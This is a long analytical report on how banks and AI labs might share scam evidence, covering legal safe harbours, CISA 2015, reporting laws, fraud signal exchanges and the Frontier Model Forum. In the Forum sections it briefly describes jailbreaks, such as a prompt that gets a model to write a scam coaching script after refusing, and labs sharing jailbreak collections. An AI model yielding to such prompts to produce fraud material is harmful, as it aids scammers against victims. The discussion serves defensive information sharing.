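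The lab can't join this arrangement, because Section 314(b) is open only to institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programmes, such as banks, brokers and casinos, and to associations of them. FinCEN allows other companies to operate an association for its members, but a lab that did so would not be entitled to use the banks' information to look for offenders among its own customers. The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 similarly protects some sharing between regulated firms, which do not include AI labs.

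If no safe harbour applies, a bank can still write to a lab, but its lawyers have to justify the disclosure under the general rules. Some will decide that a report with no obvious benefit to the bank isn't worth the effort.

### Whether CISA 2015 covers a romance scam

Both banks and AI labs can use the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). It lets companies share threat information with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Its protections include limits on liability, exemption from public-records requests and safeguards for legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that these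 protections apply only to qualifying information that a company shares as the statute requires.

The information has to be a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure. The definition of an indicator covers information needed to describe or identify, among other things:

- a method of defeating a security control;
- a method of causing a legitimate user to help defeat one unwittingly;
- other attributes of a cybersecurity threat.

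The statute defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it. It excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms, so Daniel's breach of a chatbot's usage policy isn't enough by itself to count as a threat.

A phishing message that tricks someone into giving away a password fits the definition well. Daniel's script probably does not, because the teacher logged in to her own account and sent her own money. Daniel deceived her, but nobody broke into anything. The coaching call is a closer case because it was meant to get her past the bank's checks, but those checks protected her savings rather than a computer system. The trading site's domain would qualify if the site stole passwords or installed malware. If it only displayed false profits,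 the bank would have a weaker argument.

The mule accounts, which received and passed on the stolen money, are unlikely to qualify because they show where the money went rather than how anyone attacked a system. US government guidance on the Act also lists financial information among the kinds of personal data unlikely to relate directly to a cyber threat. Companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated before they share an indicator.

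CISA 2015 therefore does not cover the whole report. The bank could share the qualifying technical indicators under the Act and the rest under ordinary privacy law. The Act would also be little help to a UK bank facing a claim under UK law.

### A law that keeps expiring

CISA 2015 is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. The text Congress passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, moved the expiry date from 30 September. It became Public Law 119-103 the next day, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

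Federal funding was due to run out on the same date, and Congress had not extended it as of 6 December, according to News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). This matters because Congress has put the recent extensions of CISA 2015 into funding bills. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. That bill could include another short extension of the Act, but this is not guaranteed.

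The Act has already lapsed twice. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November. It expired again on 30 January 2026 and came back into force on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).

Business groups want a ten-year renewal of the cyber threat information-sharing law in the annual defence bill, Starks reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Banks and utilities are among the industries asking for it, DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The main obstacle is in the Senate, where homeland security committee chair Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll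 Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

A lapse removes the Act's protection from new disclosures but doesn't make sharing them illegal. Earlier disclosures stay protected under a clause reproduced in United States Code's *Effective period* (2019). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan. The 2025 lapse also created doubts about taking part in information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), the membership bodies through which firms in one sector exchange information about security threats, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025).

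There is less evidence that companies stopped sharing. Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that officials and experts feared the government was getting less information from businesses during the 2025 lapse, but this fear was not a measurement. Another lapse would change little for the teacher's bank, because most of its file was probably outside the Act already. It would matter more to a bank with a list of password-stealing sites.

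### When competing labs share what they know

A bank and an AI lab don't usually compete, so a fraud report from one to the other raises few antitrust problems. Labs do compete with each other, but if OpenAI tells Anthropic which domains Daniel's group uses, and Anthropic decides for itself what to do, the exchange has an obvious purpose other than reducing competition. An agreement between the two companies not to serve a certain group of customers would be riskier, particularly if some of those customers turned out to be honest.

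CISA 2015 includes an antitrust exemption, but it has the same problem with definitions. It covers cyber threat indicators and related help, and may not cover a romance scam script. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading labs, has its own information-sharing agreement.

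A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may make labs more cautious anyway. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month. The complaint concerns the pace of development, not fraud. A promise to slow development could limit what customers can buy, which is much closer to the usual concerns of antitrust law than sharing a list of scam domains is.

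Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be easier to revise and less likely to protect a harmful agreement. But it doesn't bind courts, and the September case came from private subscribers, who could still sue over conduct that regulators had approved. A lab's lawyers may therefore want more protection than most of these experts think the lab needs.

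### What labs have to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| Law | Who reports | Most relevant threshold for fraud | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | More than $1 billion in losses from one incident, with the model acting without meaningful human oversight | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
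| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Much the same, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Serious harm to property or to a person's health | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 15 days for these harms |

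SB 53 covers some fraud. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be theft, including theft by false pretences, if a person did it. The case of Daniel's group still falls far short of that definition, because six workers supervised the conversations and the three known victims lost £97,000.

Even a very large fraud would be unlikely to cause $1 billion in losses. Wei and Heim mention a scam that used general-purpose AI to steal $25.6 million, about one-fortieth of the threshold. The dating-app network's 25,000 users would have had to lose an average of $40,000 each. A single incident would have to cost more than the FBI's total for romance scam losses in a whole year. SB 53's alternative threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which a fraud is even less likely to cause. The RAISE Act sets a similar bar,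 so neither state law is likely to produce reports about ordinary scam campaigns.

The EU's threshold is much less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, and sets no minimum sum for harm to property. The victim's lawyer could argue that losing £41,000 in savings is serious, and that the chatbot contributed by making Daniel's messages convincing. The lab's lawyer could reply that the model only translated affectionate messages, as it does for honest couples, and that the people who sent them caused the loss. A campaign with thousands of confirmed victims would be a stronger case for reporting, but the text of the Act doesn't settle that case either.

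A bank's report could affect the answer by supplying the proof of losses that the lab lacks, so the lab may have a reason not to investigate closely. Wei and Heim found a related problem in other industries, where few reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies accountable, because people are less willing to report voluntarily if they expect penalties.

Wei and Heim also describe the benefit of collecting reports from several groups. In one study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that others had also submitted. Fraud evidence is at least as scattered, but none of the three AI laws requires a bank to tell a lab about a scam. California's law lets the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services,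 but this doesn't help with a case as small as the teacher's.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for labs to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to what the bank needs. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to look for serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to help users and other outsiders report such incidents by telling them about any direct channels that exist. The code does not require a channel for fraud teams, and a lab could argue that most scams are not serious incidents. But a bank could cite the code when asking a lab where to send evidence of large losses.

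## Joining an exchange of scam and abuse signals

The bank could give its evidence to a signal exchange instead of writing to each lab. A signal exchange is a shared database that organisations use to pass on indicators of scams or abuse. The bank would submit the gold-trading club's domain once, and a domain registrar, an advertising platform, another bank and an AI lab could all check it against their own records. Exchanges handle far more cases than an investigator could write up, but the shared indicators usually leave out most of what she knows about how the scam works.

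### From a submitted domain to a decision

An entry for the gold-trading club might contain the following (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of indicator | Domain |
| Value | The club's web address |
| Dates seen | 2 March to 30 May |
| Category | Investment scam |
| Source | UK bank, from three customer complaints |
| Who may see it | Vetted members only |

Standard fields let a member's software quickly compare thousands of entries with its own records, but they have no place to describe how a scam unfolded, such as three weeks of courtship or a call from a fake compliance officer.

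Most exchanges vet their members. The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* compares 12 private-sector exchanges that were operating in the US in November 2025. Some ask applicants for references, an accreditation or an interview, and some expect them to have their own analysts. Membership can be free, or the price can depend on how much data a member wants and how fresh it has to be.

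Exchanges also differ in how they check entries. The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) takes all its entries from other organisations' feeds. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a Netherlands-based non-profit that helped to found the exchange, writes in *The Global Signal Exchange* (2025) that whoever supplies the data controls who receives it, and that trusted users report back when a site has gone or an entry was wrong. The quality of an entry therefore depends heavily on its source and on whether members send corrections.

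Companies in Lantern, an exchange for information about child sexual exploitation, do more of the checking at the start. The technology industry group Tech Coalition, which runs Lantern, requires them to review signals by hand before uploading them and to add at least one tag from a shared list, according to its *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

A Lantern match gives a company reason to investigate but doesn't prove wrongdoing. The company has to do its own review and can act only if the account or content breaks the company's rules. After a match on the gold-trading club, a registrar might suspend the club's domain and an advertising platform might reject its next advert. An AI lab could look for customers who had asked its model to write something for the club's site.

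### Who runs the Global Signal Exchange

Press accounts differ on who owns the GSE. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* calls it Google's. PPC Land describes it as a UK non-profit that belongs to Oxford Information Labs (OXIL), a technology research organisation, with Google as co-founding partner. IT Brief New Zealand names OXIL as the operator. OXIL says it co-founded the GSE, a UK-based non-profit, with GASA and Google in 2025.

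GASA's original announcement, from October 2024, adds a fourth name, the DNS Research Federation, a UK non-profit whose data platform the exchange would use. It listed the founders as GASA, Google and the Federation. Google contributed money, AI tools and its first batch of data, more than 100,000 web addresses from dishonest merchants on Google Shopping. Emily Taylor, who co-founded the Federation, is chief executive of both the GSE and OXIL, according to GASA's *Emily Taylor*. Her overlapping roles may explain some of the confusion.

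According to the best-supported description, OXIL runs the exchange and Google helped to found and fund it. None of the founders describes Google as the owner. The bank's lawyers would still want to see the membership agreement to confirm which legal entity would receive the data.

The exchange grew from 50 million to 135 million signals in three months, according to GASA's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025). GovTech Singapore's *First government agency to join the GSE* (2025) reported that by September 2025 it was tracking more than 380 million signals and had over 30 members. IT Brief New Zealand later put the total at 1.2 billion signals.

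These totals count signals, and a single phishing site could account for several of them because the platform behind the GSE combines more than 100 feeds. The totals don't show how many sites were taken down, or whether the GSE is getting closer to its founders' goal of halving online fraud within a decade.

After a UN fraud summit in March 2026, the GSE described finance as its next stage and said it was talking to several major banks and payment companies, New Business reported. The teacher's bank may reach the exchange faster through Cifas, a UK fraud-prevention body that has connected its intelligence from nearly 800 organisations to the GSE, according to SecurityBrief UK. The investigator should ask Cifas which kinds of record it passes on, because it may pass on scam websites but not mule accounts.

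### Exchanges for banks and for child safety

Meta trades fraud signals with partners in finance, retail and telecoms through its Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE), which has run since 2024. If Daniel's group had advertised on Facebook and written to the teacher on WhatsApp, her bank could send Meta the club's domain and the phone numbers, and Meta could look for the group's other adverts and profiles.

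FIRE connects its partners to Meta, not to AI labs, but WhatsApp has passed at least one lead to OpenAI. A bank's evidence could therefore reach a lab through Meta, though this has not clearly happened in any public case.

Financial firms have shared intelligence about cyber threats since 1999 as members of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information sharing and analysis center. It would be a natural place to report a fake banking site that steals passwords, but a romance scam is further from its purpose. An AI lab would not normally see what members share there.

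| Exchange | Who runs it | Who takes part | What they share | Published volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | OXIL, with GASA and Google as co-founders | More than 30 members in September 2025, including Google, Meta and Microsoft; Cifas joined later | Web addresses, domains, IP addresses, emails | 1.2 billion signals |
| FIRE | Meta | Meta and partners in finance, retail and telecoms | Fraud and scam signals | None given by the Aspen Institute |
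| FS-ISAC's Intelligence Exchange | FS-ISAC | Financial firms | Cyber threat intelligence | None given by the Aspen Institute |
| Lantern | Tech Coalition | 31 companies at the end of 2025, three of them financial | Web addresses, file hashes, account details, keywords and AI prompts | 983,602 signals in 2025 |

Membership numbers can overstate how much companies share. Some companies get their lawyers to approve an agreement, often pay for access, and then neither contribute data nor answer requests, according to people the Aspen Institute interviewed. Many others hesitate to join because of legal worries. The exchanges also have no standard way to measure their effect, so a bank can't easily tell which one is worth the effort.

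Lantern publishes the most detailed results of the four. One of its cases resembles the problem that banks and AI labs face. While investigating a group that appeared to be producing child abuse material and arranging to meet children for money, Meta shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of the material. According to the Tech Coalition, these payments would have been hard to recognise without Meta's signals and context. Block closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities.

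In total, companies reported acting on about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern signals (the Tech Coalition gives both 31,504 and 31,485). The Tech Coalition's total since 2023 is 164,575, which leaves about 133,000 for the first two years, or about 66,500 a year. The 2025 figure is less than half that average, although the number of companies that met Lantern's standard for active engagement rose from 12 to 23.

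Changes in how companies count may explain some of the drop, and reporting is voluntary, so the true figures could be higher. The mix of data probably matters too. Web addresses and hashes (digital fingerprints of files) made up 96% of the signals in 2025, and account details made up 0.7%. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse a decline in account information and to get companies to share more recent events, because old signals often lead to activity that the recipient has already dealt with.

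### Which AI labs take part

Google, Meta and Microsoft all belong to the GSE and develop AI models. They have other reasons to want lists of scam sites, because all three sell advertising and between them they run a search engine, email services and several social networks. Google's first contribution came from its shopping service, and Microsoft has also described sharing data with the exchange. This doesn't establish that the staff who investigate misuse of the AI assistants Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot receive the signals.

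OpenAI's public role is different. It joined GASA as a Foundation Member on 2 December 2025. GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* lists contributing to research, sitting on the global advisory board and working with other sectors as parts of that role. It contains no promise to submit indicators to the GSE or search for those submitted by others. It quotes Will McCants, who heads Intelligence and Investigations, the team that should receive the bank's report. For a fraud investigator, meeting his staff at a GASA event might be the most useful result of the membership.

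OpenAI also supplies the AI models for Scam.org, a free service that GASA launched in March 2026. People can ask its assistant, in more than 50 languages, whether a message, website, call or offer looks like a scam. Security companies contribute threat intelligence, and victim organisations such as AARP in the US provide support. If the teacher had described Daniel's gold-trading club to the assistant before she sent her first £500, it might have warned her.

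When Scam.org launched, GASA planned to add a reporting tool within months and feed the reports into the GSE, according to *Global Anti-Scam Alliance Launches Scam.org with OpenAI and Key Partners* (2026). Scam.org has since joined the exchange. Such a tool could add a lot of new information because most victims never tell the authorities. According to GASA, in a study of 58,900 adults across 42 markets, 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year, but only 3% had reported one.

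GASA says OpenAI's role in Scam.org is to provide the technology. Scam.org would send victims' reports to the GSE, where OpenAI's investigators could see them only if OpenAI had access to the exchange. GASA has not said whether OpenAI has this access, or whether it can use the reports to look for scammers among its own customers.

### What the industry accord commits companies to

On 16 March 2026, eleven companies signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) at the UN summit in Vienna. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists them as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss & Co, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. Anthropic is not on the list, and The Next Web pointed out that Apple and TikTok are also missing.

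The commitments are voluntary, and companies carry them out under their own policies. On information sharing, they promise "collective efforts to share best practices and other information" about scams, as far as the law allows. They mention GASA and the GSE as examples of where this could happen. A company could keep that promise by giving a talk at a GASA conference, without submitting a domain. The accord does not require signatories to feed data into the GSE or draw from it, although The Next Web reported that they would do both.

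The signatories also promise one kind of reporting channel for police and trusted government partners, and another for a company's own customers and users. A bank that wants to report somebody else's ChatGPT account doesn't clearly belong in either group. But it could argue that OpenAI has little reason to make banks use a form for reporting web content when it has promised to hear from police and users about scams.

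The accord sets no numerical targets or deadlines and doesn't require the companies to publish results. It also names no organisation to keep a list of signatories or check their progress, so outsiders can't easily find out whether more companies have joined or what has changed. Privacy Guides' *Big Tech Creates "Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud"* (2026) criticised it at the time for giving little technical detail about how the companies would achieve its aims.

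Google's separate promises for 2026 are easier to check. It promised to share more information through the GSE and to publish guides on sharing data and referring cases to the police. Four months after signing the accord, OpenAI reported that it had shared indicators from the Cambodian case with industry partners and authorities. This is consistent with the accord, but OpenAI and Meta were already exchanging information about scammers in 2025, so OpenAI might well have done the same without signing it.

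The accord's signatories also ask governments for "Good Samaritan" protection from liability for companies that act against scams in good faith. If such a law covered banks, it could make a cautious bank lawyer much more willing to approve a report to a lab. The signatories want payment services to add more friction than services for communication or social contact do. One argument for this is that a payment is often the last chance to stop a scam. But most of the signatories run services that would face the lighter requirements, and no bank signed.

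A parallel initiative led by the UK includes banks, unlike the accord that OpenAI signed. The UK government's *Operationalising a Global Public-Private Partnership on Fraud* lists ten countries, the International Banking Federation, the telecoms firm Virgin Media O2, and four of the accord's signatories: Meta, Google, Amazon and Match Group. It does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, the two labs that a fraud investigator is most likely to want to reach.

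### What a lab can learn from a domain

The Aspen Institute sorted the data in the exchanges it studied into seven types: domains and IP addresses, phone numbers, financial account numbers, transaction details, email addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and identity checks. None of these covers a scammer's script or the prompts that produced it. One of the 12 services, the US wireless industry's Secure Messaging Initiative, handles suspected scam texts, but a text is usually only the scammer's first contact with a victim.

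This suits companies that can block things. A bank can stop payments to a listed account, and a telecoms firm can block a listed number, without knowing about Daniel's courtship of the teacher. A lab that wants to change how its model responds to scammers needs examples of what they ask for, which a list of domains doesn't contain. The GSE's public leaderboards are meant to show where abuse happens and which service providers need help to stop it, but they have a similar gap, because a list of scam websites doesn't show whether a chatbot translated the messages.

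Indicators can still help a lab find the examples itself. If a scammer included the club's domain when asking a chatbot to write the club's welcome page, a lab that gets the domain from an exchange can find that prompt and read the rest of the account's activity, including the romantic messages and the script for the coaching call. Anthropic's early bans of two North Korean accounts show that matching other people's indicators can work if the lab's records contain one of them.

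Matching on domains also picks up conversations from people checking whether a site is a scam. Suppose that 400 conversations mention a listed domain, and that people checking for scams outnumber scammers by three to one, the top of OpenAI's estimate. About 300 of the conversations would come from people checking the site, and 100 from scammers. The real share from scammers could be lower, since a worried customer is likely to paste in the whole link, while a scammer translating love letters doesn't need to include it.

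A lab that automatically banned everyone in this group would mostly be banning potential victims. A reviewer or a decent classifier could easily tell "Is this site genuine?" from "Write a welcome page for this site". The 300 questions are also useful. If dozens of people ask about the same new trading site in one week, the lab may know about the scam before any bank does. It could submit the domain to the GSE without identifying the people who asked, if its privacy terms allowed that.

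Exchanges could also carry more than indicators. Lantern already accepts keywords and generative AI prompts. Companies shared 32,729 of these in 2025, about 3% of all its signals, but the Tech Coalition doesn't report how many were prompts. It separately counts signals about AI-related abuse material, which rose to 5,641 from 327 the year before. All 5,641 were web addresses shared by social media companies, most often links to apps that create fake nude images. For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI services and start a working group on how they should share and use signals.

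A fraud exchange could copy the idea by adding a field for distinctive wording and a few tags for how the scam works, such as "coaching call" or "release fee". These would contain much less personal data than a full conversation. They would also need some explanation, because honest businesses charge fees and phone their customers too. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights, warned that low-quality signals and missing context could make companies less willing to take part. A tag with two or three sample lines might be enough for a lab analyst to find the coaching script, even if the compound had just bought a new domain.

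## Sharing through AI industry and government bodies

Labs also exchange information with one another and with governments through bodies that handle more technical material than a scam exchange does. If one of these bodies accepted the bank's account of how Daniel's group works, several labs could learn about it at once. But the companies and officials behind these bodies were mostly concerned with weapons, hacking and AI systems that escape their developers' control, and a romance scam doesn't fit any of these categories well.

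### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body for leading labs. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

**Information sharing** is continuous and goes in several directions. Two labs that tell each other every month about new scam scripts are sharing information.

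**Incident reporting** starts with an event that meets set criteria. The report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, often because a law requires it. A lab that told California's Office of Emergency Services about a billion-dollar theft would be reporting an incident.

**Incident response** is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected company's own staff. A lab does this when it closes Daniel's accounts and looks for connected ones.

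The Forum argues that minor events and near misses should be shared voluntarily, because a very broad duty to report would bury serious incidents among minor ones. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. A regulator or a lab with a safety inbox can receive reports but may still lack the staff to act on them.

By this reasoning, the teacher's loss of £41,000 is a case for information sharing, because it is far below the thresholds in the state laws but other labs could learn from it. The Forum runs its own sharing arrangement, so the bank might expect to be able to share the case there.

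### What the Forum's members share

*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement, signed by all the Frontier Model Forum's member firms in March 2025, to share information about risks from frontier AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it. Banks, telecoms firms, police forces and AI developers outside the Forum can't submit anything. The bank would have to send its report to a member, allow the member to pass it on, and hope that the member did. The sample report above lets the lab pass on only the domain.

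Whatever a member shares must fall into one of three categories.

| Category | What it covers | What might qualify in Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways to defeat a model's safeguards or disrupt how it works, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse) | A prompt that reliably gets a model to write the coaching script after it has refused |
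| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is responsible and their indicators | A reseller that used stolen cards to open accounts for the compound |
| Capabilities of concern | Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks | Possibly, evidence that a model could run thousands of romance scams without human help |

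The examples in the right-hand column are guesses, and most of the bank's file would not qualify even on a generous reading. The chatbot translated what the compound asked it to, so nobody had to defeat a safeguard. The "threats" category covers threats *to* models, so it doesn't cover Daniel's group, which uses a normally functioning model against people.

The Forum's examples do not include fraud. The examples are not exhaustive, but in 2025 the Forum described the scope as narrow and intended for major risks to national security and public safety.

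Fraud cases might reach other labs less formally. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried out briefings on its members' publications, including OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and helped to notify researchers at other firms. OpenAI's reports often cover scams, but the Forum has not said whether any of the briefings did. A briefing on a published report would mostly save the other labs reading time.

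### What members may do with the information

A company that receives information through the Forum may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These cover nearly everything a lab might want to do about fraud.

| Remedy | Permitted uses that seem to cover it |
|---|---|
| Ban accounts | Threat detection and security; incident response |
| Add detection | Monitoring and detection systems; safeguards |
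| Change usage policy or access rules | Safety guidance development |
| Change model training | Safe development of models |
| Change an evaluation or release decision | Model evaluations; safety research |

The ninth use, vulnerability assessments, is for finding and fixing security gaps in a company's own systems.

Under safe development, the Forum says members may generate synthetic data for fine-tuning to address known safety gaps, a technique that would suit fraud particularly well. A lab could have a model write several thousand artificial conversations based on an anonymised description of Daniel's method. It could add conversations between honest couples, decide what a good response to each request would be, and train its chatbot on the results.

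None of the training data would contain the teacher's words. A bank lawyer who refused to let a lab train on the teacher's messages might let it generate artificial conversations from a description that identifies nobody. The bank would still need to explain how the scam differs from an ordinary courtship, or these conversations would teach the model to suspect everyone who writes affectionately in a second language.

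The labs have already agreed on terms for using shared information in training, one of the hardest remedies for an outsider to obtain, but they haven't applied those terms to ordinary fraud.

### A progress report without numbers

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that Forum members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker.

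Fraud teams and labs face the same difficulty with a request like "make this sound warmer", which could come from a scammer or an honest user. A similar dataset for fraud could pair scammers' requests with nearly identical ones from honest users, and record how a model should answer each. The Forum already has experience getting competing labs to work together on such material.

Outsiders can't tell from the update how many items the members shared, whether all six contributed, or how long a company took to fix a weakness that another had found. The Frontier Model Forum also reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but does not say what they were or whether any involved training.

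Lantern, the child-safety exchange, publishes how many signals companies shared and how many accounts they acted on, though its material is at least as sensitive as the Forum's. It is reasonable to keep some details secret, since a published jailbreak helps attackers, but the Forum could publish similar counts without describing any jailbreaks. Counts would be a crude measure, because one jailbreak that works on every model matters more than a hundred that work on one. They would at least help readers tell a busy exchange from one in which two companies do most of the sharing.

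The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. It may later create channels for governments and other "relevant stakeholders". That phrase could include banks, but the Forum has not mentioned them.

### Should the Forum take fraud cases?

The Forum argues that sharing works because its scope is narrow. It can bring together the teams that build technical fixes for a few risks and give them information they can use. It says a vague mandate would burden those teams with material that lacks context, while the people who need a particular item might never get it. It also wants to focus on risks that are hard to address through existing channels for more general AI problems.

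Fraud could easily cause the overload the Forum fears. If each of the six members submitted 50 scam cases a week (an invented figure), each would receive 250 from the others. Many would be variations on the same few scripts. A specialist in biological weapons would have no use for any of them and might start ignoring the Forum's messages.

The objection is that existing fraud exchanges share domains but not the scripts and prompts a lab could learn from. Anthropic shared its dating-app findings with other labs, which suggests labs find this kind of sharing useful, at least case by case.

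The labs could avoid much of the overload by sharing methods of operation instead of individual cases. Those 250 cases might reduce to five or six scripts, which a separate group of fraud specialists could handle without involving the biologists. The Forum has less reason to share domains and phone numbers, because other exchanges already do. Its argument is therefore good against sending every scam through the present arrangement, but not against having a small fraud group within the Forum.

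The labs have already used the Forum for something other than weapons and hacking. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum about illicit distillation. A developer distills a model by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. The companies wanted to stop Chinese competitors from doing this in breach of their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether the companies were using the March 2025 agreement or a separate one.

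Daniel's group also breaks the terms of service, and detecting it may take similar work, because in both cases a lab could have to recognise that many apparently unrelated accounts belong to one customer. The labs might reply that large-scale copying is closer to "unauthorised access", and that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But distillation also takes business from the labs, whereas Daniel's group may be paying for its subscriptions. Commercial interest could explain why distillation reached the Forum first.

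### The AI-ISAC that has yet to appear

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed the AI-ISAC, a center for sharing information about AI threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such center for a technology rather than an industry. The plan assigned the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and a Commerce Department body that works on AI standards to promote the sharing of intelligence about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, which includes banking.

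Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and weaknesses in AI models. A fake banking site that a chatbot helped write would probably fit that scope, but the gold-trading club might not, since it stole no passwords. The government had not settled the center's design, so it was unclear whether the bank would be allowed to submit a case.

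On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told reporters that the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials had a couple of options to consider, and he knew of no launch date. He wanted the center to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to be designed well enough that the industry would not feel a need to set up a parallel group later.

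The center does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan. In March, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described it as something the plan called for. As of July, the newest story under CyberScoop's AI-ISAC tag was from 3 February.

IT-ISAC, the center for information technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government shouldn't build a separate ISAC for AI. Its reasons are that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that phishing and custom malware don't have their own ISACs, and that an ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and the existing centers exchange intelligence through a national council, so the government can already send them any information it has about AI threats.

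The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and attention. But its argument applies well to fraud. Daniel's group used an advert, a messaging app, a phone call, a website and four bank accounts as well as a chatbot, so a center that looked only at the chatbot would miss most of the scam.

The labs' fraud investigators would have to belong to the same center as the banks, but the banks' center, FS-ISAC, is for financial firms. Unless existing centers admit labs or regularly pass cases to one another, a bank's report could circulate among security professionals without reaching anyone who can search a chatbot's records.

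Labs can work with existing information-sharing centers. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC to explore how AI could improve the cyber defences of state and local governments and critical infrastructure. This connects OpenAI with a center, but the pilot is meant to help defenders use AI, not to collect their evidence of how criminals use ChatGPT.

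The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook in January 2025 on how AI providers, developers and adopters can voluntarily share information about incidents. A bank that uses AI could count as an adopter. Because the playbook is about cybersecurity, an attack on the bank's own AI system would fit it much better than a scam in which the scammers used another company's chatbot to translate their messages.

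### A group for banks and labs, but only for software flaws

In July 2026, the White House announced a group that comes closest to bringing together the organisations a fraud channel would need. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the group connects leading AI developers with providers of essential services so that they can share information about software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI and avoid duplicating work. Officials were worried about attacks on the software behind financial institutions, hospitals and energy networks.

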